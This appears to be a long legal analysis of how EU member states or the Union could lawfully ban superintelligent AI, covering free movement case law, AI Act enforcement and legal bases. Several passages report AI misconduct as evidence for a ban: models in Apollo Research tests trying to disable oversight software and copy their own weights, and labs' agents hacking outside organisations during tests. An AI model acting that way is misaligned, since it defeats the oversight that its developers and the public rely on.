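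The supply ban restricts goods and services directly, because a laboratory in another member state could no longer sell its model in the country. The use ban has almost the same effect. In a 2009 case, the Court held that Italy had restricted imports by forbidding motorcyclists to tow trailers, because people do not buy a product they may not use.

The training ban interferes less with free movement because it does not stop imports, and the Court has tolerated bans on production. In *Groenveld* (1979), a Dutch company that wanted to make horsemeat sausages argued that Dutch rules preventing sausage makers from doing so restricted exports. The Court upheld the rules because they applied to all production, whether for the home market or for export. Later judgments made it somewhat easier to challenge restrictions on exports, but a training ban that applies to every model would still have a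 good chance of surviving such a challenge.

Freedom of establishment is the more likely ground for a challenge. A Swedish laboratory that wanted to open a training centre in the country with the ban could argue that the ban made the move pointless. A purely local laboratory would find this harder to argue, since the treaty freedoms do not normally apply to situations confined to one member state. But few companies able to train such a model would be purely local, because most would have foreign investors, customers or subsidiaries.

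A restriction is lawful if the government can justify it. The treaty accepts public policy, public security and human health as reasons for limiting trade in goods and services and freedom of establishment. The Court also accepts other important public interests if the law does not discriminate. These grounds are much broader than those for a new derogation from the AI Act, which can only be based on protecting the environment or the working environment. The measure must also be proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for achieving its aim and goes no further than necessary.

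### Banning an activity on moral grounds

*Omega* (2004) is the most helpful judgment for a government that wants to ban something its neighbours allow. The company Omega ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser guns at sensors on each other's jackets. The equipment came from a British company, and such games were lawful in Britain. The Bonn police authority banned games in which people shot at each other because it considered playing at killing an affront to human dignity, which the German constitution protects.

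The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the prohibition. According to Law and Pluralism's summary, *Omega Spielhallen- und Automatenaufstellungs-GmbH v. Oberbürgermeisterin der Bundesstadt Bonn*, Union law did not prevent Germany from banning the commercial exploitation of "games simulating acts of homicide". Public policy could justify the ban only if a fundamental interest of society faced a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, but the other member states did not have to share Germany's idea of dignity. The Court explained in its press release that the ban was proportionate partly because it covered only the version of the game with human targets. Omega could still offer other laser games.

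In Omega (C-36/02), the Court of Justice upheld a German ban on laser games that simulated killing people, partly because the ban covered only that type of game. A superintelligence ban could be similarly narrow if it used a demanding capability test, which would spare ordinary AI. A threshold of 10^25 training operations would be broader, closer to closing every laser arcade in Germany.

*Omega* also suggests a different argument for the ban. Germany did not have to prove that laser games made people violent, because it objected to the activity itself. A parliament could likewise declare that creating a machine superior to people in nearly every mental task is incompatible with human dignity, whether or not the machine is dangerous. This would avoid much of the argument over evidence. However, the dignity argument would need support in the national constitution, and the parliamentary record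 would have to show that dignity was the reason for the ban. If the debates were all about extinction, a judge would treat the ban as a safety measure and ask for evidence that superintelligence was unsafe.

### Precaution and hypothetical risk

The precautionary principle did not help Upper Austria, but it can justify restrictions on free movement while a risk is uncertain, as long as they are not based on a guess. The leading case is *Monsanto Agricultura Italia* (2003). Companies had put foods made from genetically modified maize on the market through a simplified EU procedure for foods substantially equivalent to existing ones. In 2000 Italy suspended trade in the products because they contained traces of modified protein, although its national health institute had found no risk to consumers.

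The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that Italy could use the safeguard clause in the EU's regulation on new foods as a precaution. According to the Court's press release, a government does not have to wait until a danger is fully proven, but it must give detailed reasons, not general ones. The judgment rules out "a purely hypothetical approach to risk", according to its headnote. The government needs a risk assessment that is as complete as the circumstances allow and that indicates the measure is needed.

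Italy had less success with a later ban on growing one of the same types of maize. EUbusiness recounts that Italy prosecuted Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer who planted it despite the ban. In 2017 the Court held that Italy could take emergency measures only if it was evident that the maize posed a serious risk. The precautionary principle could not replace that condition, which was set by EU law on genetically modified food. A ban on superintelligence would face a similarly strict test if the Court found that the AI Act covered the matter after all.

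Where the Union has not harmonised the rules, the test is more generous to member states. In a 2003 case on vitamins in food, the Court held that a member state may restrict a product if studies are inconclusive but real harm to health remains likely should the risk materialise. A judgment reproduced by Lexploria, on the parallel rules of the European Economic Area, also lets each country choose how much risk to accept. The country must still base its measure on scientific evidence, and courts may review it.

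These cases all involved existing products. Scientists could feed modified maize to animals, but nobody can test a superintelligent model. A court could treat the risk as hypothetical for that reason, but the resulting rule would be odd, because a government could act against a small danger it had measured but not against a possibly enormous one that became measurable only once it was too late. The Court's phrase "as complete as possible" leaves room for evidence about the models that lead up to superintelligence.

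### The evidence a government could offer in 2026

The government's case would rest mainly on experiments on existing models. In December 2024, for example, Apollo Research reported tests in which several leading models had a goal that conflicted with their developers' wishes. Some tried to disable the software overseeing them, or to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. The government could also cite findings by the Act's scientific panel and, if it could obtain them, the serious-incident reports that providers must send to the AI Office.

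The member state could also cite the EU's own Code of Practice, under which companies plan for loss of control. The Commission could hardly call that risk imaginary in court. Expert opinion would also carry some weight. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

A developer would reply that testers designed many of these experiments to provoke bad behaviour, and that a signature is not a risk assessment. Experts also disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and when. That disagreement does not defeat the government's case, since the precautionary principle exists for such uncertainty. The government would find it harder to extrapolate from present models, because some researchers expect their faults to grow with capability and others expect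 better training to remove them.

A government with a careful, up-to-date assessment could probably show that the risk is more than hypothetical. It would then have to show that it needs a ban.

### Whether narrower rules would be enough

Developers would propose alternatives such as a licence for each large training run, outside testing at set stages, secure data centres, or a duty to stop when a model shows certain abilities. If one of these protected the public equally well and restricted trade less, the ban would be disproportionate.

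In 2002 Greece banned all electrical and electronic games, including computer games, on all premises except casinos. It wanted to stop illegal gambling on converted game machines, which it could not easily tell from harmless ones. The Court ruled against Greece in 2006. It found that Greece could have used less restrictive measures and enforced them properly, and that it had failed to notify the ban.

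The comparison weakens a government's case for using a crude threshold because superintelligence is hard to define. The difficulty of telling dangerous models from harmless ones does not justify banning both, at least while inspectors could examine them.

The trailer case is more favourable to a ban. The Commission argued that Italy could have allowed motorcycles to tow trailers on some roads or under some conditions, but the Court upheld the total ban on road-safety grounds. It said that a member state need not prove that no other conceivable measure would work as well, and may choose simple rules that people can follow and officials can enforce. A ban on training above a tested level of capability is simpler to enforce than a licence whose conditions depend on understanding how the model works.

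If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, as advocates of a ban argue, a licensing authority would have no safe conditions to write into the licence. Much therefore depends on whether a court regards developers' safety methods as proven. A ban with an end date, or one that parliament must review every two years, would be easier to defend than a permanent one, because precautionary measures address uncertainty that research may reduce. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is closer to this kind of ban than the American bill is, since it calls for a prohibition that lasts until scientists agree on safety.

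A developer would also challenge the suitability of a training ban, arguing that banning training in one country merely moves it across the border. The government could reasonably answer that it is responsible only for its own territory, and that many harmful activities continue elsewhere. But the Court expects a government to pursue its aim consistently, so this answer is less convincing if the government funds foreign laboratories working towards superintelligence or buys their products.

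### Online services from other member states

A supply ban has another problem if customers use the model over the internet. Under the country-of-origin principle in the e-commerce directive of 2000, the member state where an online company is established regulates its services, and other member states may not restrict them.

Austria passed a law that required large communication platforms, wherever they were based, to handle complaints about illegal content and publish reports. Google, Meta and TikTok, which serve Austria from Ireland, objected. In *Google Ireland and Others* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that under the e-Commerce Directive, a member state may not impose "general and abstract measures" on a whole category of online services from other member states. Because the directive does not permit such measures, the Court did not consider whether Austria's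 law was necessary.

The directive lets a country act against a particular service if the service harms, or seriously threatens to harm, public policy, public health, public security or consumers. The country must first ask the provider's home state to act, and must notify that state and the Commission if the home state does too little. In an urgent case it may act first and notify them afterwards. The Court reasoned that a country could not follow these steps for a law covering every provider, because it would not know which home states to ask.

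The general supply ban would therefore fail against online services from elsewhere in the Union, however strong the evidence. OpenAI, for example, serves its EU customers through an Irish company. The ban could still bind domestic laboratories, and also companies that sell directly from outside the Union, since the directive does not protect those companies. Residents could therefore keep using a superintelligent assistant supplied from Ireland, even though local firms could not legally offer one.

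A parliament might try to avoid this result as Miller did, by moving the duty from the provider to the user, which the use ban already does. The Commission's comments on the French bill show that it looks at a law's practical effect, so it would probably answer that banning every customer from using a service restricts the provider just as much. The training ban does not have this problem, because training a model is not an online service to a customer.

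### Freedom of science and freedom to conduct a business

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states when they implement Union law. The Court treats a government that relies on an exception to free movement as implementing Union law, so a developer challenging the ban could invoke the Charter. Article 13 protects academic freedom and provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business.

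*Commission v Hungary* (C-66/18, 2020) is the main authority on academic freedom. In 2017 Hungary required universities from outside the European Economic Area to also teach in their home country and to operate under a treaty between that country and Hungary. The rules threatened the Central European University in Budapest, which was accredited in New York State but did not teach there. Hungary said it was protecting public order and the quality of education. The Court found no convincing evidence for this and held that the rules breached freedom of establishment, academic freedom and the freedom to conduct a business.

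The judgment treats academic freedom as covering institutions as well as individual scholars. A university whose researchers wanted to train a superintelligent model could therefore claim it, and a company could argue that Article 13 also protects commercial research, since it does not limit "scientific research" to universities. But Article 52 permits limits on this freedom if they are set out in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate. The Charter also forbids the reproductive cloning of human beings, so its drafters considered a complete ban on creating one particular thing compatible with scientific freedom.

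Hungary's rules affected everything a university did, whatever its subject. A narrow training ban would be easier to defend because it would leave nearly all AI research lawful. The freedom to conduct a business would add little to a challenge, because the Court allows governments to limit it for a wide range of public purposes. For both rights, the Court would consider the same evidence and alternatives as in the free-movement test. A training ban with a 10^25 threshold would again be the hardest to defend.

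### How the case would reach a judgment

Without waiting for the Commission, a developer could ask a national court to declare that the ban does not apply to it, or break the ban and defend itself when prosecuted. If the ban clearly conflicts with Union law, the judge sets it aside for that case. If the conflict is unclear, the judge can make a preliminary reference asking the Court of Justice to interpret Union law, and a court of last instance normally must.

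The companies in *Google Ireland* had spent more than a year in the Austrian system before the reference, which the Court received in June 2022. The Court answered it in November 2023, and those seventeen months are close to its average in recent years. After the Court answers a reference, the case returns to the national judge, who applies the answer.

The Commission can also bring infringement proceedings under Article 258 TFEU. It sends a letter of formal notice, to which the government usually has two months to reply, and then a reasoned opinion with a deadline. If the government does not comply, the Commission may take the country to the Court of Justice, but nobody can force it to. For an ordinary infringement, the Court's first judgment declares the breach but imposes no fine. To obtain a fine, the Commission has to return to the Court and show that the country did not comply with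 that judgment.

Greece reached that second stage with its games ban. When the Commission's two-month deadline expired in August 2007, ten months after the first judgment, Greece had taken none of the measures needed to comply. In June 2009 the Court ordered it to pay a lump sum of €3 million, plus €31,536 for each further day of delay. Penalties have since grown, and in 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for disregarding a judgment on asylum.

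The Commission can ask the Court for an interim order if waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. Austria tried to ban lorries carrying certain goods from part of a motorway in Tyrol to reduce air pollution. The president of the Court suspended the ban in July 2003, two days before it was due to start, and the Court found it disproportionate in 2005. If a country disobeys an interim order, the Court can add daily penalties, as it did in 2021 when it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over the disciplining of judges.

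Suspending a ban on superintelligence would be a harder decision. The judge weighs what each side could lose, and a company's financial losses from delay seldom count as irreparable. If the government were right about the danger, a model trained during the suspension could cause harm that no later judgment would undo. A court that took the evidence seriously might therefore leave the ban in force until it had decided the case. It would have less reason to do so for a ban on using models that people in neighbouring countries already used safely.

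### How long a contested ban might last

The time that a disputed national law survives varies enormously.

| National law | Decision against it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| France: social media for under-15s | Constitutional Council | 24 days after parliament's vote, before the law took effect |
| Austria: lorries in Tyrol | Interim order | Before the ban took effect |
| Austria: duties for platforms | Preliminary ruling | More than two and a half years after the law took effect |
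| Hungary: foreign universities | Infringement judgment | Three and a half years after the law passed |
| Greece: electronic games | Infringement judgment, then a second with penalties | Four years after the law passed, then nearly seven |

A superintelligence ban that survived constitutional review and escaped an interim order might remain in force for two to four years, or longer if the government defied the first judgment. A ban on training might well survive a court challenge and stay in force. The standstill period before adoption would add to the timeline, and could last more than a year if the Commission announced plans for its own rules.

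A law can achieve much of its effect before a court rules against it. The Central European University had moved most of its teaching to Vienna by the time the Court ruled against Hungary's law. A laboratory facing prosecution would probably also train its model elsewhere instead of challenging the ban in court, especially if its directors risked prison. Companies can claim compensation if a breach of free movement is serious enough, as the Court confirmed in *Berlington* (2015) for Hungarian slot-machine operators. A state's failure to notify its law does not by itself entitle them to damages.

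## Legal powers for a ban by the Union itself

If the Union banned superintelligence, nobody could argue that the ban conflicted with the AI Act or cut one country off from the common market. The Commission can already make a company withdraw a single dangerous model, but prohibiting superintelligence in general would require a new law. The Union may pass a law only if an article of the treaties empowers it to, and no article mentions AI.

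### What the Commission can do about a single model

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as an escalating sequence that starts with requests for documents and information.

The next step is an evaluation. *Article 92*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives two possible reasons for one. Either the provider's information is not enough to show whether the provider complies, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at Union level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative. The Commission may then demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. An evaluation does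 not by itself take the model off the market.

The Commission may order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. It may also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, so the Commission could perhaps order one without evaluating the model. A court would still expect good evidence for such a drastic step. Before making any request, the AI Office may negotiate with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

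Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request, breaks the Act's rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. The Commission must show intent or negligence and hear the provider first, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fine for a large company is 3% of turnover, so one that expected to earn far more than that from superintelligence might pay the fine and continue.

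So far the Commission has only requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models, and that in others the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

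Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Lisbon in November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92, requested a measure under Article 93 or fined a provider.

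The investigation has exposed a disagreement about whether the Act covers models still in testing. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exclusion exempts them. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This view is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions, because a company whose model escapes from a test has not supplied it to anyone. Even if a court accepted the official's view, the Commission could act only after the escape, which might be too late for a superintelligent model.

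The Commission has a better argument about models that a company uses in its own systems. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses from the rules on models, but the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A laboratory that used a superintelligent model in its own coding agent could then face an order under Article 93. But the document is not binding, and an order to withdraw a model from the market might not make the laboratory stop using it internally.

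### Why these powers do not amount to a ban

In October Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Commission cannot turn that opinion into a general rule, because Articles 92 and 93 concern a particular provider's model and the Commission has to justify each decision with evidence about that model. It could in theory withdraw every superintelligent model that reached the market, but developers could lawfully keep training new ones and offering them until it acted.

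The Commission can change parts of the Act without a new law by adopting delegated acts. Parliament and the Council authorise it to adopt these acts and can block them within three months. Under Article 290 TFEU, delegated acts may change only the non-essential parts of a law. The European Commission's *Article 97* lists every power to adopt them under the amended Act. These powers cover matters such as the list of high-risk uses and the thresholds for systemic risk, but not Article 5, which contains the prohibited practices.

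None of the listed powers is a good substitute. The Commission could add a computing threshold for models far larger than today's, but providers that crossed it would only face more duties. It could also add uses of AI to the high-risk list, but only within eight existing areas such as employment and policing, and classifying a system as high-risk does not prohibit its sale.

*Article 112* of the Act requires the Commission to review each year whether Article 5 needs new prohibitions, and to propose amendments to the Act if necessary. The Commission's first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), confirms that only legislation can change Article 5. Under the report, a new prohibition requires a practice outside the current list that undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and a gap in other EU law.

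A ban on superintelligence would struggle to meet the requirement of a gap in existing law, because the Act already covers loss of control, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) pointed out when enforcement began. The Commission reasoned similarly in the review when one member state suggested prohibiting AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. It considered the danger adequately covered by existing law but promised to keep monitoring the issue.

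Most member states at the consultation saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. This is weak evidence of their current views, because the meeting took place in May 2025 and the review's incident data end that month, more than a year before the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Parliament and the Council have since extended Article 5 anyway, adding a ban on AI-generated intimate images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December.

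### The limit set by *Tobacco Advertising*

The natural legal basis for a Union ban is Article 114 TFEU, on which the AI Act mainly rests. It lets Parliament and the Council, which votes by qualified majority, harmonise national laws so that the internal market works better. Article 1 of the Act, as reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, accordingly gives the Act's purpose as improving the internal market. A ban could not be based on Article 114 if it only protected humanity and did not also improve the internal market.

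The Court explained this limit in *Tobacco Advertising* (C-376/98, 2000). Germany had challenged a directive that banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship by tobacco companies, and the Court annulled it. The Court held that Article 114 gives the Union no general power to regulate the market. A law based on it must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. Differences between national laws and an abstract risk that they will obstruct trade are not enough to justify such a law.

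The Union could ban tobacco advertisements in magazines, because magazines cross borders and some countries' advertising rules could keep them out. But the directive also banned advertisements on ashtrays and parasols in cafés, which did not make it easier to trade in those products. It also let member states keep stricter rules, so they could still keep out products that complied with it.

The judgment does allow the Union to pursue other aims through Article 114. If a law really helps the market, protecting health can be a decisive reason for what it requires. In 2003 the Union adopted a narrower ban on advertising in the press, on radio and online, which the Court upheld in 2006.

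### Banning a product to improve the market

In *Swedish Match* (C-210/03, 2004), the Court accepted a product ban as a way to improve the internal market, even though nobody can trade in a product once it is banned. The Union had banned snus, a moist tobacco that people put under the lip, everywhere except Sweden. Swedish Match wanted to sell it in Britain and argued that Article 114 could not support the ban. The Court replied that national laws on snus had differed when the Union first acted in 1992, and that harmonising them may mean allowing a product, setting conditions for it or even prohibiting it.

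The company also complained that the Union still allowed cigarettes, which are more dangerous. The Court thought the difference in treatment was justified because snus was new to most of the countries concerned. Milder rules would have been less effective at preventing harm because they would have let a harmful product become established in the market.

That reasoning suits a ban on supplying superintelligence, which would also stop a new product while leaving older ones on sale. The ban would be part of a law that lets all other AI circulate freely, so the Union could argue that it makes the market more predictable for everyone else. However, snus was already a real product, and nobody doubted that tobacco was addictive. For superintelligence, the Union would have to rely on forecasts and on experiments with weaker models.

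A moral objection can also lead to a valid ban. In 2009 the Union prohibited most trade in seal products because many Europeans thought the hunts cruel. Inuit organisations and fur traders challenged the law, and in 2015 the Court confirmed that Article 114 was a proper basis for it, because traders faced different rules in different countries. Some member states had already passed their own bans and others were considering them.

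### Prohibiting development as well as sale

Article 114, the internal-market article, can be the basis for a law that regulates how a product is made. In 1991, the Court held that the Union should have used the internal-market article for a directive on waste from factories that made titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Environmental rules raise a factory's costs, so differences between countries' rules distort competition between producers. The Court rejected an argument similar to the one developers would make, that Article 114 cannot reach a training run because training is not trade.

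The closest existing law is the ban on testing cosmetics on animals, which the Union also based on Article 114. It has applied to finished cosmetics since September 2004 and to their ingredients since March 2009. A ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals followed in stages and has covered every kind of test since March 2013. The Union thus prohibited a step in developing a product as well as the sale of the result.

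The Court has never ruled on whether Article 114 allowed this. France asked it to annul the testing ban, but in 2005 the Court dismissed the case without examining the ban itself, because France had challenged only one part of the directive, which could not be separated from the rest.

The cosmetics ban is also limited to animal tests that a company carries out to meet the cosmetics rules. Other laws, such as those on chemical safety, can still require animal tests. A training ban that copied this wording would stop a laboratory from training a superintelligent model for sale in the Union but might allow it to train one for its own use.

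The EU's 2014 regulation on clinical trials is a better model for a wider ban. It forbids any gene therapy trial that would alter a person's germ line, the genetic material that passes to their children. The prohibition applies to universities as well as companies, whether or not they plan to sell a treatment. The regulation is based on Article 114 and a treaty article on the safety of medicines. The germ-line prohibition is one provision among many rules for trials, and a ban on training superintelligence would likewise be easier to defend as part of a wider law on how companies develop AI than as a separate law.

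The Union probably could not stop a government from building superintelligence solely for its own army, because national security remains the member states' responsibility. A regulation based on Article 114 could impose fines, but not the prison sentences that the American bill contains. The Union would need a directive under Article 83(2) TFEU for prison sentences, which would set minimum rules that member states then write into their own criminal law.

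### Whether national bans would justify a Union ban

Advocates of a ban might try to create the differences between national laws that the Court looks for. If one or two national parliaments prohibited superintelligence, companies would face conflicting rules, which the Union could then harmonise with its own ban.

Under *Tobacco Advertising*, future obstacles need only be likely. In a 2016 case about menthol cigarettes, the Court accepted that national laws would probably diverge further, partly because international guidelines already recommended restricting flavours. At the end of 2026 there is little comparable evidence about superintelligence, since nobody appears to have introduced a bill to ban it in any member state. A government bill in one large country would change that, and an international recommendation might too.

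This strategy would work better for training than for supply. The AI Act very likely pre-empts a national ban on supply, so the Commission could remove it by taking the country to court, and the Union would not need a new law. National bans on training may well be lawful, which would leave differences between national laws for the Union to harmonise.

For supply and use, the Union has an easier argument that does not depend on national bans. After the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, it amended its 1991 firearms directive to prohibit civilians from owning certain semi-automatic weapons. The Czech Republic challenged the amendment, arguing that it concerned public security, not the market. The Court dismissed the challenge in 2019 (C-482/17). It held that once the Union has harmonised a field, it may adapt its law to new circumstances and dangers, and that judges should consider the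 amended law as a whole. A ban on supply, written as an amendment to the AI Act, could rely on this judgment. So could a ban on use, since Article 1 of the Act already covers use.

The strategy also has a political risk. Differences between national laws allow the Union to set a common rule, but it need not choose the strictest one. Parliament and the Council could respond to a French or Danish training ban by guaranteeing laboratories the right to train models under supervision anywhere in the Union. The country with the ban would then have to ask the Commission for permission to keep it.

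### Subsidiarity and proportionality

Under subsidiarity in Article 5 TEU, the Union may act in a shared field only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the Union can achieve it better. A ban on superintelligence should pass this test, because a country cannot protect itself while its neighbours build it. In the menthol case, Poland argued that people smoked menthol cigarettes mainly in a few countries, which could deal with the health effects alone. The Court disagreed, because the law also aimed to create a single market for tobacco products, which no country could do by itself.

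National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity. If objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. Objections reached that threshold three times in the procedure's first ten years, and the Commission withdrew one of the three proposals. The Court of Justice appears never to have annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity.

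The Union would find it easier than a national parliament to show that a ban is proportionate. When the Union legislature makes complex political and scientific choices, the Court usually asks only whether the measure is manifestly inappropriate. Developers could invoke the Charter against the Union too, and would again argue that evaluation and withdrawal are enough. As with a national ban, a ban based on a narrow capability test would be easier to defend than one based on a threshold of 10^25 operations.

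An amendment to the AI Act banning supply and use would probably be valid if the Union gathered careful evidence. The validity of a training ban is less certain, especially for models nobody intends to sell, because its connection with the market is weaker and the Court has never ruled on a comparable prohibition.

### Other legal bases

If the institutions doubted Article 114, or could not agree to use it, they could consider four other routes.

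| Route | Vote in the Council | Parliament's role | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 352 TFEU | Unanimity | Must consent | One government can block it |
| Article 122 TFEU | Qualified majority | Receives information at most | Needs an economic emergency |
| Enhanced cooperation | Qualified majority to authorise it; then only participating states vote | Must consent to the authorisation | May not obstruct trade between member states |
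| International agreement | Usually qualified majority | Usually must consent | Other countries must agree |

Article 352 lets the Union act to achieve one of its objectives, but only when no other treaty article gives it sufficient power. Those objectives include the well-being of its peoples, so a ban on purely internal training might qualify. The Union may not use the article to extend its powers beyond the treaties' general framework. Germany's constitutional court also requires a German statute before the country's minister may vote to use the article.

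Article 122 is quicker because it allows the Council to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" on a proposal from the Commission, without Parliament's agreement. During the energy crisis of 2022, the Council used it to reduce gas consumption and tax energy companies' surplus profits. Governments have since stretched it to cover other problems, and in 2025 Parliament sued over its use for €150 billion of defence loans. If a rogue AI system had already disrupted payments or power supplies, the Council might use Article 122 to halt the most dangerous training runs for some months. A permanent ban adopted before such a crisis would be very hard to describe as a response to the economic situation.

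Enhanced cooperation allows at least nine member states to adopt a law that binds only them, as a last resort when the Union cannot agree within a reasonable period. Several groups of countries have used it, for example to create a common patent. It does not create new powers, so the group would still need a legal basis such as Article 114. The law also must not conflict with existing Union law, and Article 326 TFEU forbids barriers to trade between member states. Nine countries could therefore not close their markets to a model that the AI Act lets companies sell. They might be able to ban training if they still let in models from the rest of the Union, but laboratories could move to one of the other eighteen countries.

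An international agreement would be the best way to cover the leading laboratories, most of which are outside the Union. Agreements that the Union concludes bind its institutions and member states, and override its ordinary legislation. The Union has already signed one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024. It requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need "a moratorium or ban", but it prohibits none. A treaty against superintelligence would be effective only if the United States and China joined, and could take many years. The Union would probably also have to pass a law to enforce the treaty, and that law would still need a legal basis, such as Article 114.

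### A Union law that lets each country opt out

Parliament and the Council could also leave the decision to the member states. They did this for genetically modified crops in Directive 2015/412, which they based on Article 114 after years of deadlock over approving new crops. The directive lets a member state keep a crop out of its fields even if the Union approves it. While the Union is still considering the crop, the member state can ask the company to exclude that state's territory from the approval. After approval, the member state can ban cultivation on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects.

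For crops that the Union had already approved or was considering, member states had until 3 October 2015 to ask for an exclusion. Seventeen, including Germany, France, Italy and Poland, did so for their whole territory, as did Wallonia in Belgium and three parts of the United Kingdom, then a member. The companies did not object to the requests, and in 2016 the Commission removed these territories from the approval of the only genetically modified maize that farmers were allowed to grow in the Union.

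An equivalent clause in the AI Act could allow any member state to ban training superintelligent models on its territory. It would remove the doubt over whether the Act pre-empts such a ban, and governments that opposed a ban could vote for the clause because it would not require them to adopt one. Laboratories could still avoid a national ban by moving elsewhere.

Extending the clause to supply would be much harder. The directive on crops covers only cultivation, and a country that opts out must still allow trade in approved genetically modified products. In 2015 the Commission proposed letting countries also opt out of the use of genetically modified food and animal feed. Parliament rejected the proposal by 577 votes to 75. Many members objected that it was unworkable and would bring back checks at internal borders. Copies of an AI model cross borders more easily than animal feed does.

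The crop directive also forbids national bans whose reasons conflict with the Union's own assessment of environmental risk. A country may ban modified maize because it does not suit the landscape or organic farms, but not because the country disagrees with the Union's scientists that the crop is safe. If the AI Act copied this condition, a parliament could cite unemployment or human dignity to justify banning superintelligence, but it could not contradict a finding by the AI Office that a developer was managing the risk of losing control. Advocates want a ban mainly because of that risk, so the drafters would have to leave the condition out.

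## The Commission's right of initiative and the digital omnibus

Parliament and the Council could not add a ban on superintelligence to the AI Act by themselves, even if every government and every member of Parliament wanted one. Under Article 17(2) TEU, the Union may pass a law only on a proposal from the Commission, unless the treaties provide otherwise. This near-monopoly is called the right of initiative. A member of the European Parliament therefore cannot introduce a bill the way Alex Sobel did as a backbencher in Britain.

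The treaties make a few exceptions. In criminal law, for example, a quarter of the member states (currently seven) may propose a directive together. Seven governments could use this power to propose prison sentences for people who break a ban, but not to create the ban itself, because such a directive may only enforce rules that the Union has already harmonised.

### Asking the Commission for a proposal

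Parliament, the Council and ordinary citizens can all ask the Commission to use its right of initiative.

| Who asks | Support needed | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament (Article 225 TFEU) | 361 of its 720 members | Make a proposal or explain why not |
| Council (Article 241 TFEU) | 14 of the 27 governments | Make a proposal or explain why not |
| Citizens (Article 11(4) TEU) | One million signatures within a year, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries | Meet the organisers and publish a reasoned answer within six months |

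A request from Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The 405 members who voted for Parliament's resolution on AI would have been more than enough. Ursula von der Leyen promised in 2019 that her Commission would answer every such request with a legislative act, provided the act was proportionate and respected subsidiarity. The promise is political, and its conditions leave her room to refuse.

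In October 2020 Parliament made two such requests about AI, one for a law on ethics and one for a law on liability for damage. The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later and a liability directive in 2022. But the Commission had announced plans for AI legislation before Parliament asked, so this is weak evidence that Parliament can push it into proposing a law it does not want.

A request from the Council can take years to produce a proposal. In November 2019 the Council asked the Commission to study new techniques for editing plant genes and, if appropriate, to propose a law. The Commission published its study in April 2021 and its proposal in July 2023. Fourteen governments that wanted a ban on superintelligence could at least make the Commission explain in writing why it would not propose one.

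A citizens' initiative needs seven organisers living in seven member states. The minimum number of signatures in each country depends on its seats in Parliament, and ranges from 4,320 in Malta to 69,120 in Germany. EU citizens who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* would have to sign again, because organisers must use an approved collection system. The Commission can refuse to register an initiative that is manifestly outside its powers. It would struggle to refuse one on superintelligence on that ground, because the internal-market article probably allows at least a ban on supply.

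### The Commission's freedom to refuse

Even a successful citizens' initiative does not oblige the Commission to propose anything, as the Court of Justice held in *Puppinck* (C-418/18 P, 2019). Puppinck and the other organisers of the One of Us initiative had collected more than 1.7 million signatures for a law to end Union funding of activities that destroy human embryos. The Commission refused to propose one in 2014, mainly because it considered the ethical safeguards in its research programme sufficient.

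The organisers argued that an initiative would be pointless if the Commission could ignore it. The Court answered that an initiative is an invitation to make a proposal, and its value also lies in the public debate it starts and the organisers' hearing in Parliament. The Commission has to examine the request and give its reasons. Because it has wide discretion over whether to legislate, judges check only whether it gave adequate reasons and made no manifest error.

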